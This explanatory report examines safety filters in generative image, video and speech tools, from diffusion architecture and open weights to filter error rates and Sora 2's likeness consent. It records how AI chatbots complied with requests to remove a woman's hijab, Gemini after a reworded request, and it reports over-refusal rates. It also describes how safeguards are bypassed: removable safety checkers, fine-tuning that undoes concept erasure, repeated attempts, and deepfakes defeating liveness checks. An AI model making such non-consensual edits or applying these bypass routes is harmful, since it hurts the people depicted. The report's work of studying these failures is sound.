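# Safety filters in generative media tools: what they can and cannot prevent when capable open models are available

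## How media generators work and where safeguards can be placed

Generative media tools are programs that make images, video or speech from a written description, a photograph or a recording. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that photorealistic images became easy to generate in 2022 and that video generators are crossing a similar threshold in 2025 and 2026. People use these tools for illustration, design and entertainment, but some use them to hurt others. The debate over how to restrain the tools is mostly about four harms.

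Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual imagery, real or generated, of a person who did not agree to it. AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is abuse material made or altered with a generative model. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, stress that it can victimise real children even where no camera recorded any abuse, because offenders edit photographs of actual children and generate likenesses of identifiable ones. In voice fraud, a criminal uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them, then uses that speech to trick someone out of money. Political deception covers fabricated images, video or audio of politicians and public events.

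Companies that run generators on their own servers block some requests and some results. But anyone can download other capable models and run them at home with no checks. What a filter on one tool achieves when another has none depends partly on where in a generator a filter can attach and who controls that part.

### From prompt to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which are neural networks that turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the three-part design behind Stable Diffusion, and newer systems follow the same basic structure.

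A text encoder splits the user's description, or prompt, into tokens (words and fragments of words) and converts them into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1 used an encoder called CLIP, whose numbers carry information about how things look as well as what words mean.

Most of the generation happens in the denoiser, which starts from a grid of random numbers, estimates how much of the grid is noise, subtracts some of that noise and repeats, often for several dozen steps. The encoded prompt guides every estimate. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive demonstration with two prompts, one for a cute bunny and another that adds a reference to Pixar. The second bunny has the same pose but is brighter and more cartoonish.

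To train the denoiser, developers take a captioned picture, add a known amount of random noise ε, and have the network estimate that noise from the noisy picture, the step number and the caption. They then adjust the network to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖², where ε̂ is the network's estimate, averaged over a very large number of pictures. The formula is the same for permitted and forbidden pictures, so the network learns whatever the captioned pictures contain.

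Rombach and colleagues ran the denoising on a compressed version of the picture instead of on its pixels, which took much less computation. Stable Diffusion 1 shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. After denoising, a decoder expands the grid back into pixels in a single pass. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and one took about five days to produce 50,000 samples on a single high-end processor. Stable Diffusion 1 needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so it could run on an ordinary gaming computer.

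Newer models use stronger parts. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), a language model that also handles images does the encoding, and a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, does the denoising. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) describes hybrids in which a model that generates its output piece by piece encodes the prompt and then guides a diffusion model. The parts have also become interchangeable. For the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese developer MOSI.AI trained a new denoiser from scratch but reused a text encoder and decoder from other models, and it used OpenAI's GPT-6 to expand short requests into detailed layouts. *Lens* (2026) has a similar prompt-rewriting component. Users can replace it without retraining the generator, which would also remove any refusals the developer had put there.

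Video generators apply the same denoising to a sequence of frames, and must also keep faces and motion consistent between frames. Many accept a still photograph as the starting point. Some speech models are instead autoregressive, meaning that they produce sound piece by piece and predict each piece from the ones before. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes one such model, which handles speech, images and text together, and lists unauthorised voice generation among the risks the company tested for.

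### Hosted services, open weights and fine-tuning

Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy of that file has the model. A hosted service keeps the file on its owner's servers. Users send prompts to the service and get pictures back, so the owner sees each request and can refuse it, log it, close the account or quickly tighten the filter. GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro work this way. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as FLUX or Z-Image. Alibaba's Qwen family includes both hosted-only and open-weight models.

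Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, note that people can use and modify open-weight models without oversight or control by the original developer. They also say that such models benefit research, access and transparency, so ending the publication of weights would mean losing some of those benefits.

The owner of a hosted service can block content but may choose not to. Anyone can set up such a service by putting a downloaded model behind a website, and many nudify apps (services that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude) run on modified open-weight models. Large companies can be permissive too. xAI chose to let its Grok video generator produce sexual content, and in late December 2025 users used Grok's image-editing feature to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on a large scale, as Kamachee and colleagues record.

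People change downloaded models mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. DreamBooth, a method from September 2022, updates the whole network and can train it on three to five pictures to generate a new face or object. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains far fewer numbers. Much of a denoiser consists of large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W unchanged, learns two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product to get W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000-by-8 B and an 8-by-1,000 A together hold 16,000. The learned tables are saved as a LoRA adapter, a small file that changes what the model generates and that its maker can publish separately for others to load.

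Most adapters need not involve abuse; artists use them to keep a style or character consistent. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that offenders can use the same methods to adapt a model to a particular child or adult. The methods also let anyone teach a model something its developer deliberately left out.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer, a service or a website can intervene at eight points between the collection of training pictures and the posting of a generated picture.

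| Place | What a safeguard does there | Who controls it | After the weights leave the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes abusive or explicit pictures before training | Model developer | Stays in effect, though fine-tuning can teach the content back |
| Model weights | Changes the trained model so that it no longer produces some kind of content (concept erasure) | Model developer | Stays at first; fine-tuning can often undo it |
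| Prompt check | Tests text and uploaded media before generation | Whoever runs the generator | Optional for the new user |
| Output classifier | Inspects the finished image, video or sound and decides whether to release it | Whoever runs the generator | Optional for the new user |
| User account | Ties requests to a person; allows limits and suspension | Service owner | Absent from a private copy |
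| Model hub | Refuses or removes models and adapters | Website that hosts the files | Limits new downloads and leaves existing copies alone |
| App | Restricts what its users can do with the model inside it | App's operator | Binds only that app's users |
| Posting platform | Removes or labels the result | Social network or other site | Still works, but only once someone posts |

A well-defended hosted service uses several of these safeguards at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes filtering of the training data, a language model that can refuse a request before it reaches the generator, a second model that checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and a check of the image before the user sees it. It also describes suspending accounts that show a pattern of biological misuse. A request that gets past one safeguard may be stopped by the next, an approach engineers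 call defence in depth.

Prompt checks and output classifiers become optional once someone downloads a model's weights. They are separate programs that run alongside the generator, and the person running a private copy decides whether to use them. A licence can forbid abuse, but Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable once the model is on someone else's machine.

Changes the developer made to the training data or the weights remain in the model file when it is shared, because they shaped the numbers in it. Fine-tuning can undo some of these changes. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", the family of methods that includes concept erasure. They report better evidence for filtering the training data, but judge protections for open-weight models immature overall. Developers also filter to different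 degrees. MOSI.AI deliberately added no content filter of its own when it prepared about three billion images for *MOSS-Image*, and relied on whatever checks the builders of the source datasets had already made.

Downloading a model does not disable safeguards at hubs, apps and platforms, because these never depended on controlling the generator. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that once someone has downloaded a model, no central authority can restrict its use, which is true of the private copy. But someone who can't fine-tune a model still has to find an adapter that somebody else made, or an app that includes one, and someone who wants to humiliate a classmate still has to send the picture to someone. Kamachee and colleagues trace this chain from developers to hubs, to the people who modify models, to apps, and finally to the sites where pictures spread, and they identify developers and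 hubs as the bottlenecks. Platform moderators never see abuse material that an offender makes on his own computer and keeps there.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1, 2022

Two releases four months apart show how much the choice of safeguard layers mattered. Both models are now outdated and don't indicate what current tools can do.

OpenAI began previewing DALL-E 2 to a small group of trusted users in April 2022. By 18 May, it was ready to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). A beta version followed in July. The weights stayed on OpenAI's servers throughout. OpenAI's announcement, *DALL·E 2*, lists filters on prompts and uploaded images, automated and human monitoring, and measures to stop the model producing photorealistic faces of real people. Users had to register with a verified email address, and OpenAI could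 suspend them.

OpenAI also filtered the model's training data. It ran classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned images to find violent and sexual ones, and set the thresholds to favor removing harmless images over keeping harmful ones. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. As a test, OpenAI trained two versions of another image model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it, but it also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, and OpenAI had to reweight the remaining images to compensate.

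OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company preferred to filter out too much training data rather than too little, because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. That reasoning is sound for a hosted service. When the weights are open, though, anyone can teach the model what the filters removed.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 in August 2022 and published the weights. The release came with a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and with a safety classifier "included by default" to remove results that "may not be desired by the model user". As described, the classifier spares users images they do not want to see, but does little to protect a third person whom a user wants to depict. Stability AI added that users could readily adjust the classifier's parameters. They could also remove it entirely. In the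 download folder for CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the safety checker is a separate component, and the text encoder, denoiser and decoder all work without it.

The earlier layers did little to make up for this. The *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that developed the model, warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". Investigators later found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the training images.

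Modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1 became effective tools for making NCII. Researchers got some explicit pictures from DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case of anyone successfully using it at scale to make NCII of particular people. The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence is somewhat uneven, because misuse of an open model leaves traces on public hubs and forums, while the owner of a hosted model holds the best record of attempted misuse. The two releases also differed in training data, access, accounts and weights, so we cannot tell from the outcome which difference mattered most.

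Stable Diffusion 1 could not render legible text, according to its model card, but in October 2026 the open-weight MOSS-Image reproduced about 96% of the text in a test built from page-length passages. Stability AI still publishes weights, and its *Stable Safety* describes a licence that prohibits unlawful or exploitative use of its most capable models. The company first changed course with Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, by filtering adult images out of the training data, a safeguard that users could not simply switch off.

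## Prompt checks and output classifiers on hosted services

Users of a hosted service cannot remove its filters, and the owner can run much heavier checks than the optional classifier that came with Stable Diffusion 1. Hosted services therefore give a fair idea of how well filtering works when users cannot switch it off, and of how many harmless requests it blocks.

### The route of a request

When a user uploads a photograph of a mayor and asks ChatGPT Images 2.5 for a picture of police arresting him, a language model first checks whether the request breaks the rules. OpenAI released this version in September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the previous version used text classifiers for this step.

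The language model that receives a prompt before the generator does may also rewrite it. ChatGPT did this for DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image model, and could refuse the request instead. Images 2.0 has a slower "thinking" mode, in which a reasoning model plans the picture. OpenAI trained that mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable one, so someone who asks for a picture of the mayor being arrested might get an anonymous man in handcuffs.

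The service also has to check the photograph and the text together, because a portrait of the mayor and a request for a picture of an arrest are each harmless but combine to make a fake news photograph. OpenAI does this with a monitor, a model trained to reason about the company's content policies. If the monitor finds a violation in the text or the upload, the service generates nothing.

Uploads go through a separate check for CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes two methods. Hash matching calculates a short fingerprint of the uploaded picture and compares it with those of known abuse images. A classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection software, estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. Google offers partners a similar pair of tools, one for known videos and one for unknown images and videos, according to WeProtect Global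 Alliance's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material*.

Hash matching works only on pictures that somebody has already found and listed. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* notes that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting hub, now also keeps a list of AI-generated abuse images. But a picture that a generator has just made is not on any list, so a service needs classifiers to check its own output.

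An output classifier inspects the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it. Some violations are visible only at this stage. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that an early version of the model occasionally drew public figures users had not named, which no check on the user's words could have caught. OpenAI added a classifier that looked for public figures in the finished images. Video requires more checking. For Sora 2, its 2025 video generator, OpenAI scanned the frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound.

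Checks of this kind take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of computing power in some launches. In a few domains, including self-harm, the company reduces this load by running a small, fast classifier first and sending only the cases it flags to the large model. Cases the classifier does not flag never reach the large model, so OpenAI sets the classifier to err on the side of flagging.

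### Thresholds and the scale of the errors

A classifier usually produces a score, and the service's owner sets the threshold above which a score is too high. OpenAI's free moderation model, for example, returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (forbidden requests the filter lets through) but increases false positives (harmless requests it blocks).

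In this illustrative example, which uses invented error rates, a service receives 100 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 in total, breaks the rules. The volume, at least, is realistic. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, which is 100 million in a little over four hours.

| Threshold | Forbidden requests caught | Forbidden requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that are correct |
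|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.5% | 50 | 5 million (5%) | About 1 in 500 |
| Middle | 98% | 200 | 1 million (1%) | About 1 in 100 |
| Lenient | 90% | 1,000 | 100,000 (0.1%) | About 1 in 12 |

At the middle setting, the filter catches 9,800 of the 10,000 forbidden requests, or 98%. It also refuses 1% of the 99.99 million harmless requests, which is about a million. Roughly 99 in 100 refusals are therefore mistakes, because harmless requests are so much more common than forbidden ones.

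One refusal is very weak evidence against a user. If a filter wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and the errors fall at random, someone who makes 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one refusal. A service that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly close the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong.

A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which moving the threshold cannot do. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so human reviewers would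 have about half as many pictures to check.

False negatives add up when people try again. If a filter has a miss rate of 2%, the chance that it stops all of 20 independent tries is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about a third. After 35 tries, the chance of at least one success is slightly better than even.

Real tries are not independent. A filter that detects a particular request well may block it every time, while a user who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Still, the owner has good reason to count attempts. If the service suspends an account after three blocked tries, the chance of success on that account falls from about 33% to about 6%. The user can open another account, so the benefit depends on how hard the service makes that.

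### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is unusually useful because it reports both how often the filters missed harmful videos and how often they blocked harmless ones. OpenAI used thousands of prompts that outside testers and its own staff had collected while trying to get forbidden videos. It ran these prompts through a version of the model that does not refuse, graded the resulting videos, and checked which ones its filters blocked.

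| Category | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The self-harm filter caught more harmful videos than any other filter and also refused more harmless ones, as one would expect from a strict threshold. Strictness does not explain why the extremism and hate filter did better than the violence filter on both measures. Perhaps harmful and harmless examples are easier to tell apart in extremism and hate.

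The share of ordinary requests that the filters refused was probably well below the percentages in the table, though OpenAI did not publish it. The prompts behind the table came from people who were probing the limits of the rules, so even the harmless ones probably looked suspicious, unlike a request for a birthday card.

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged each image ten times and found by consensus that 685 broke the rules. The filters caught 658 of these, a success rate of 96.1%, and missed 27. OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the results were safe. That figure includes the 2,427 images that broke no rule, so it partly measures the generator as well as the filters.

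The difference matters more for thinking mode, where the filters caught only 87.5% of the forbidden images. Even so, 99.2% of the results were safe, because only 6.7% of the images generated broke the rules, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode. Training the model to redirect bad requests made up for weaker detection. A hosted service can choose either approach, and OpenAI's results suggest that someone who looks only at the filters will misjudge how safe the service is.

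The September test of Images 2.5 used a new set of hostile prompts. The two versions of the model showed users a forbidden image in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, against 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. None of these differences was statistically significant. In the April test, Images 2.0 had let through only 0.9%. Comparing percentages between these system cards tells us little, because OpenAI changed both the test and the way it sorted the results.

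In the September test, the filters blocked some kinds of harmful content much more reliably than others. On prompts for sexual images, the stronger version of Images 2.5 blocked 89.1% and showed a forbidden image for 0.52%. On prompts about wrongdoing such as crime, it blocked 10.2% and showed a forbidden image for 2.86%. Nudity is visible in the picture itself, but whether a picture of a document or a face will help with a fraud often depends on what the user does with it later.

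Some of the samples were small. The result for extremism was 0%, but the published percentages are consistent with a test of only about 39 prompts. A filter that failed on 7% of such prompts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of showing no failures in a test that size. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with about 193 prompts, so the 0.52% would represent a single image.

A forbidden image counts as a miss only if the automated grader labels it as forbidden. If the filter and the grader fail on the same kinds of image, the statistics leave out those misses. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors. A fuller test would have people check a sample of the images that both the filter and the grader passed.

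The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report how often harmless requests were refused, although OpenAI published that rate for Sora 2 and so knows how to measure it. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether a drop in forbidden images came from more accurate filtering or a stricter threshold.

### Filters on top of filters

Defence in depth works best when the filters miss different pictures. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of forbidden pictures. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, only 1% get past both. If both checks miss exactly the same pictures, 10% still get through.

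OpenAI's April figures show how close real filters come to having independent errors. Of the 685 forbidden images, the prompt check would have missed 156 and the image check 87. If the errors were independent, about 20 images would have got past both, but 27 did. The prompt check caught 77% of all the forbidden images but only 69% of those the image check missed, so the two share some weaknesses. In thinking mode the errors were nearly independent, with 58 of 464 images getting past both checks when about 56 would be expected.

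That is a good result for stacking filters, but it comes from a fixed list of prompts. Attackers look for requests that every layer misses, and similarities between the layers make such requests easier to find. The same company writes the rules for all the layers, and in Images 2.5 the same monitor checks both the generator's inputs and its outputs. Filters that look independent on a test list can therefore all miss the same request from someone who has spent a few hours looking for one.

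Stacking filters also increases false positives. Two independent filters that each refuse 1% of harmless requests will together refuse almost 2%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives a real example from the launch of image generation in GPT-4o. OpenAI turned thousands of its outside testers' hostile conversations into an automated test, and ran it first with only the prompt and output blocks, then with the chat model's refusals as well.

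With the blocks alone, the system avoided unsafe output 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the system avoided unsafe output 97.1% of the time but wrongly refused 14.4% of permitted requests. The extra layer removed about a third of the remaining unsafe results and more than doubled the wrongful refusals. The test used hard cases, as the Sora test did, so most users would have noticed a much smaller change. Whether the extra refusals are justified depends on the harm. They seem easy to justify for preventing sexual images of children, and much harder for preventing rude cartoons of politicians.

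### What outsiders have found

Researchers can still get leading hosted models to produce images that the owners forbid, BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reported in June 2026. OpenAI added protections in response, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT*, but the researchers told the BBC that they could still get concerning images afterwards. Such a demonstration proves that a filter can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users, because the researchers were looking for failures and had no reason to count their unsuccessful attempts.

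OpenAI published test results for the new CSAM classifier, broken down by the age, race and sex of the people in the images. Five outside researchers point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) that the classifier's main signal caught only 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children. For the other racial groups, it caught between 84.5% and 90.3%.

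An average would have hidden this gap. The test images came from past cases held by NCMEC, and if they resemble the material in circulation, abuse of Black children is considerably more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues still credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures and may be doing no better. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

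Other services may well have the same weak spots. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that there are fewer than five classifiers on the market for detecting new abuse images, and that most platforms that disclose which outside product they use name either Thorn's or Google's. If a kind of picture gets past one of those two products, it probably gets past many companies' filters, so the results from two websites are less independent than they look.

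Companies that tried OpenAI's classifier before its release reported better results. At fal, which hosts image and video models, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These companies were OpenAI's early partners, so their results are not an independent audit. Still, 72% is a very high rate of correct flags for such rare material, which suggests that a service can act on the highest scores with some confidence if human reviewers handle the doubtful ones.

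Most of the outside evidence on over-blocking consists of complaints. In a post on OpenAI's forum called *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images*, one developer described an app that could not use most of the pictures its owner had generated. The rejected pictures included burgers, fries and a map. Another developer complained in *API Issue* that OpenAI's interface for developers refused requests that succeeded in ChatGPT. According to the error message in that post, the finished picture was blocked at the output stage, under the category "sexual", after the prompt had passed.

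These posts don't measure how common the problem is, because people whose requests succeed have no reason to write to a forum, but they do show who it affects. A person who gets one odd refusal can rephrase the request, but a small company that builds a product on someone else's generator has to explain the refusals to its customers and cannot adjust the filter that causes them. Such a company has a commercial reason to prefer an open-weight model, even if it has no interest in abuse.

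### Accounts, updates and reports

The owner of a hosted service keeps a record of earlier requests, so filtering can draw on a user's history as well as the current request. Ten flags in a week mean far more than one. For Sora 2, OpenAI combined automatic detection with human review to find patterns of misuse, then removed content or penalised the account. It notified the affected users and let them respond, which matters when most individual flags may be wrong.

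ChatGPT now applies escalating penalties to people who try to find child abuse material. According to Newsroom America, the service interrupts the attempt with a warning, explains the consequences and points the person towards help. It removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, though specialist support remains available. If the person continues, OpenAI may impose longer restrictions, close the account or report them to the authorities. A mild first penalty makes sense given the arithmetic above, because a wrongly flagged user loses access for one day, and the suspension still interrupts a run of 20 attempts.

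OpenAI's child safety team reports the abuse material it finds to NCMEC's CyberTipline. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange signals about people who sexually exploit children online. This partly addresses the problem of new accounts, since someone banned by one company may already be known to the next. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, investigators also use classifiers to decide which cases to open first and to reduce the amount of traumatic material they have to look at.

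A hosted service can also fix a filter for all its users at once, as OpenAI did after the BBC contacted it about the forbidden images. The fix may be incomplete, but users can no longer use the version that failed. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version, but old copies still work, and nobody counts or reports what people ask them to make.

These powers are weaker when people use the service through another company's app. OpenAI scans for CSAM in material from other companies' apps as well as its own, but it exempts customers who meet what it calls strict criteria. An app's operator usually knows more than OpenAI about the person making the request and has to do part of the enforcement itself. The video company invideo AI, another early user of the new classifier, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

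Not every service owner uses these powers fully, as xAI's handling of Grok showed. An owner that does can make abuse slower, riskier and more likely to leave a record, but it cannot control what a banned user does with a downloaded open-weight model.

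## Why a content filter cannot judge consent, identity or later use

Even a classifier that made no errors could detect only what a picture shows. A woman may make a realistic picture of herself in her underwear from her own photograph, which is her own business. If a colleague makes an identical picture without asking her, it is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

A content filter checking a picture of a woman lacks three facts: who she is (or whether she exists), whether she agreed to the picture, and what it is for. Purpose can matter even when nobody is in the picture. For example, a fake receipt for a dinner that never took place might be a film prop or part of an expenses fraud.

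A better classifier cannot correct errors caused by missing information about consent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 1,000 requests to edit a photo so that the person in it wears a swimsuit. In 200 cases the person has agreed, but nothing in the text or photo distinguishes those cases from the rest. The filter has to treat all the requests alike, so it either blocks 200 legitimate edits or allows 800 that the person never agreed to. In general, if a share p of identical-looking requests is consensual, no filter can get its error rate below the smaller of p and 1 − p without information from outside the text and photo.

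Some users write that a woman they want depicted is an ex-girlfriend, or that a receipt they want generated is meant to fool an employer, and a prompt check can act on that. But most people with bad intentions have no reason to state them in the prompt.

This argument applies to NCII and deception, but not to CSAM. No consent could make sexual images of children acceptable, so a CSAM filter only has to recognise what is in the picture, though that can be hard.

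### Recognising a person

The simplest way for a filter to check identity is a blocklist of famous names. The filter refuses any prompt that contains a listed name. OpenAI used blocklists among its filters for Sora 2 and adjusted them after testers had probed the system. But a name is an unreliable guide to whose face will appear in the output. DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had named, users can upload a photograph of someone without naming them, and many ordinary people share a name with a politician. The list also protects only famous people, so it does not cover a teenager whose classmates want to humiliate her.

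Face matching compares the face in an upload or a finished picture with a collection of known faces. It can recognize a politician the user hasn't named, but false matches multiply as the collection grows. Suppose two different people's faces match by mistake once in a million comparisons, and the errors are independent. About 1% of pictures of ordinary people would produce a false match against a list of 10,000 public figures, while each picture would produce an average of 50 false matches against a list of 50 million private citizens. Building the larger list would also create a privacy problem, because the service would have to collect the faces of millions of people who may never have used it.

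When a filter finds no match for a face, the face might belong to a private person or be invented. In October 2025 OpenAI let Sora users make reusable characters out of invented people. *OpenAI adds reusable ‘characters’ and video stitching to Sora* noted that the company had not explained how the system would tell a face made with another AI tool from a photo of a real person.

A service can avoid this problem by treating every realistic person as real. At launch, Sora 2 accepted photos as a starting point only if they showed no people, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). That rule is hard to misapply, but it also stops a grandmother from animating a family snapshot. X chose a narrower ban in January 2026, after the wave of sexualised images made with Grok. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026),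 X announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. A ban like this applies even when the person has consented, and it covers only the kinds of edit it specifies.

### Opt-in likeness in Sora 2

OpenAI tried to establish consent directly in Sora 2, which it released on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing short videos. Sora 2 was supposed to block videos of real people unless those people had enrolled through a feature called cameos, later renamed characters. To enrol, users followed a series of instructions while the app scanned their faces and ran a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Ostrovsky (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that the scan both showed that the person had agreed and supplied the data for generating their likeness.

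Enrolled users decided who else could use their likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could see all videos that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete or report any of them. They could also set preferences for their likeness, such as always wearing a fedora.

Enrolment in Sora is a much better source of information about consent than anything in the pixels, but people consented before anyone had written the video. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul enrolled, and users made videos of him being confronted by police over an invented hit-and-run and causing a scene on an aeroplane. Paul seemed to enjoy it. Someone who disliked such a video could delete it from Sora, but not from the phones of people who had already downloaded it.

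Enrolment itself was open to impersonation. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, told TIME that it got past the safeguards within 24 hours, using public footage of executives and entertainers. It succeeded with every likeness it tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system to do it. Reality Defender's chief executive said that any smart 15-year-old could find the tools. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and Ostrovsky does not report how many likenesses it tried. But a liveness check is also a classifier applied to video, so a good enough fake can defeat the step meant to establish consent. Voice-cloning services that ask for a spoken proof of consent have a similar problem.

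Users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice during Sora 2's invitation-only launch, although he had not opted in. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and OpenAI agreed to work with the union and the big talent agencies on stronger guardrails, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" in a joint statement reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI's policy already forbade those videos, so the failure was in recognising Cranston.

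For dead people, the problem was OpenAI's policy. It allowed videos of historical figures, who cannot enrol, and users made many that showed Martin Luther King Jr. in demeaning situations. His daughter Bernice King objected, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of him. The company said there were free speech interests in showing historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how others use a relative's likeness. It let estates ask for removal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, noted that the company had not made clear who counted as a historical figure or whether each family would have to apply separately.

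Living people therefore had to opt in, while dead people could be depicted until someone opted them out. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in a University of Miami law review, notes that OpenAI continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities after tightening its other rules. An estate with lawyers can watch for misuse and complain, but the family of someone who was briefly in the news decades ago probably won't. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also restricted videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers, but only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union.

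In March 2026 OpenAI loosened its rule on photographs to let users animate pictures of family and friends after attesting that everyone in them had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). It applied stricter filters to these videos than to those with enrolled characters, and stricter ones still to pictures of children. The stricter filters were a sensible precaution, because an attestation is only the user's word, which the service has reason to doubt. An attestation does not verify consent, though it may make a careless user reconsider and gives the service grounds for closing an account.

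OpenAI had little time to see how the new rule worked. It closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for outside developers' access, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, relayed a report that OpenAI was negotiating to pass Sora to a start-up making film production tools, and that no terms were settled. A professional tool could rely on the contracts film studios already sign with their actors as proof of consent, but an app open to everyone has no such contracts.

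### A rule drawn at bare skin

In October 2026 the Guardian's Johana Bhuiyan asked four AI assistants to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). Gemini first refused, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without consent, but complied when Bhuiyan reworded the request. Claude, which cannot edit images, said it would not make this edit even if it could.

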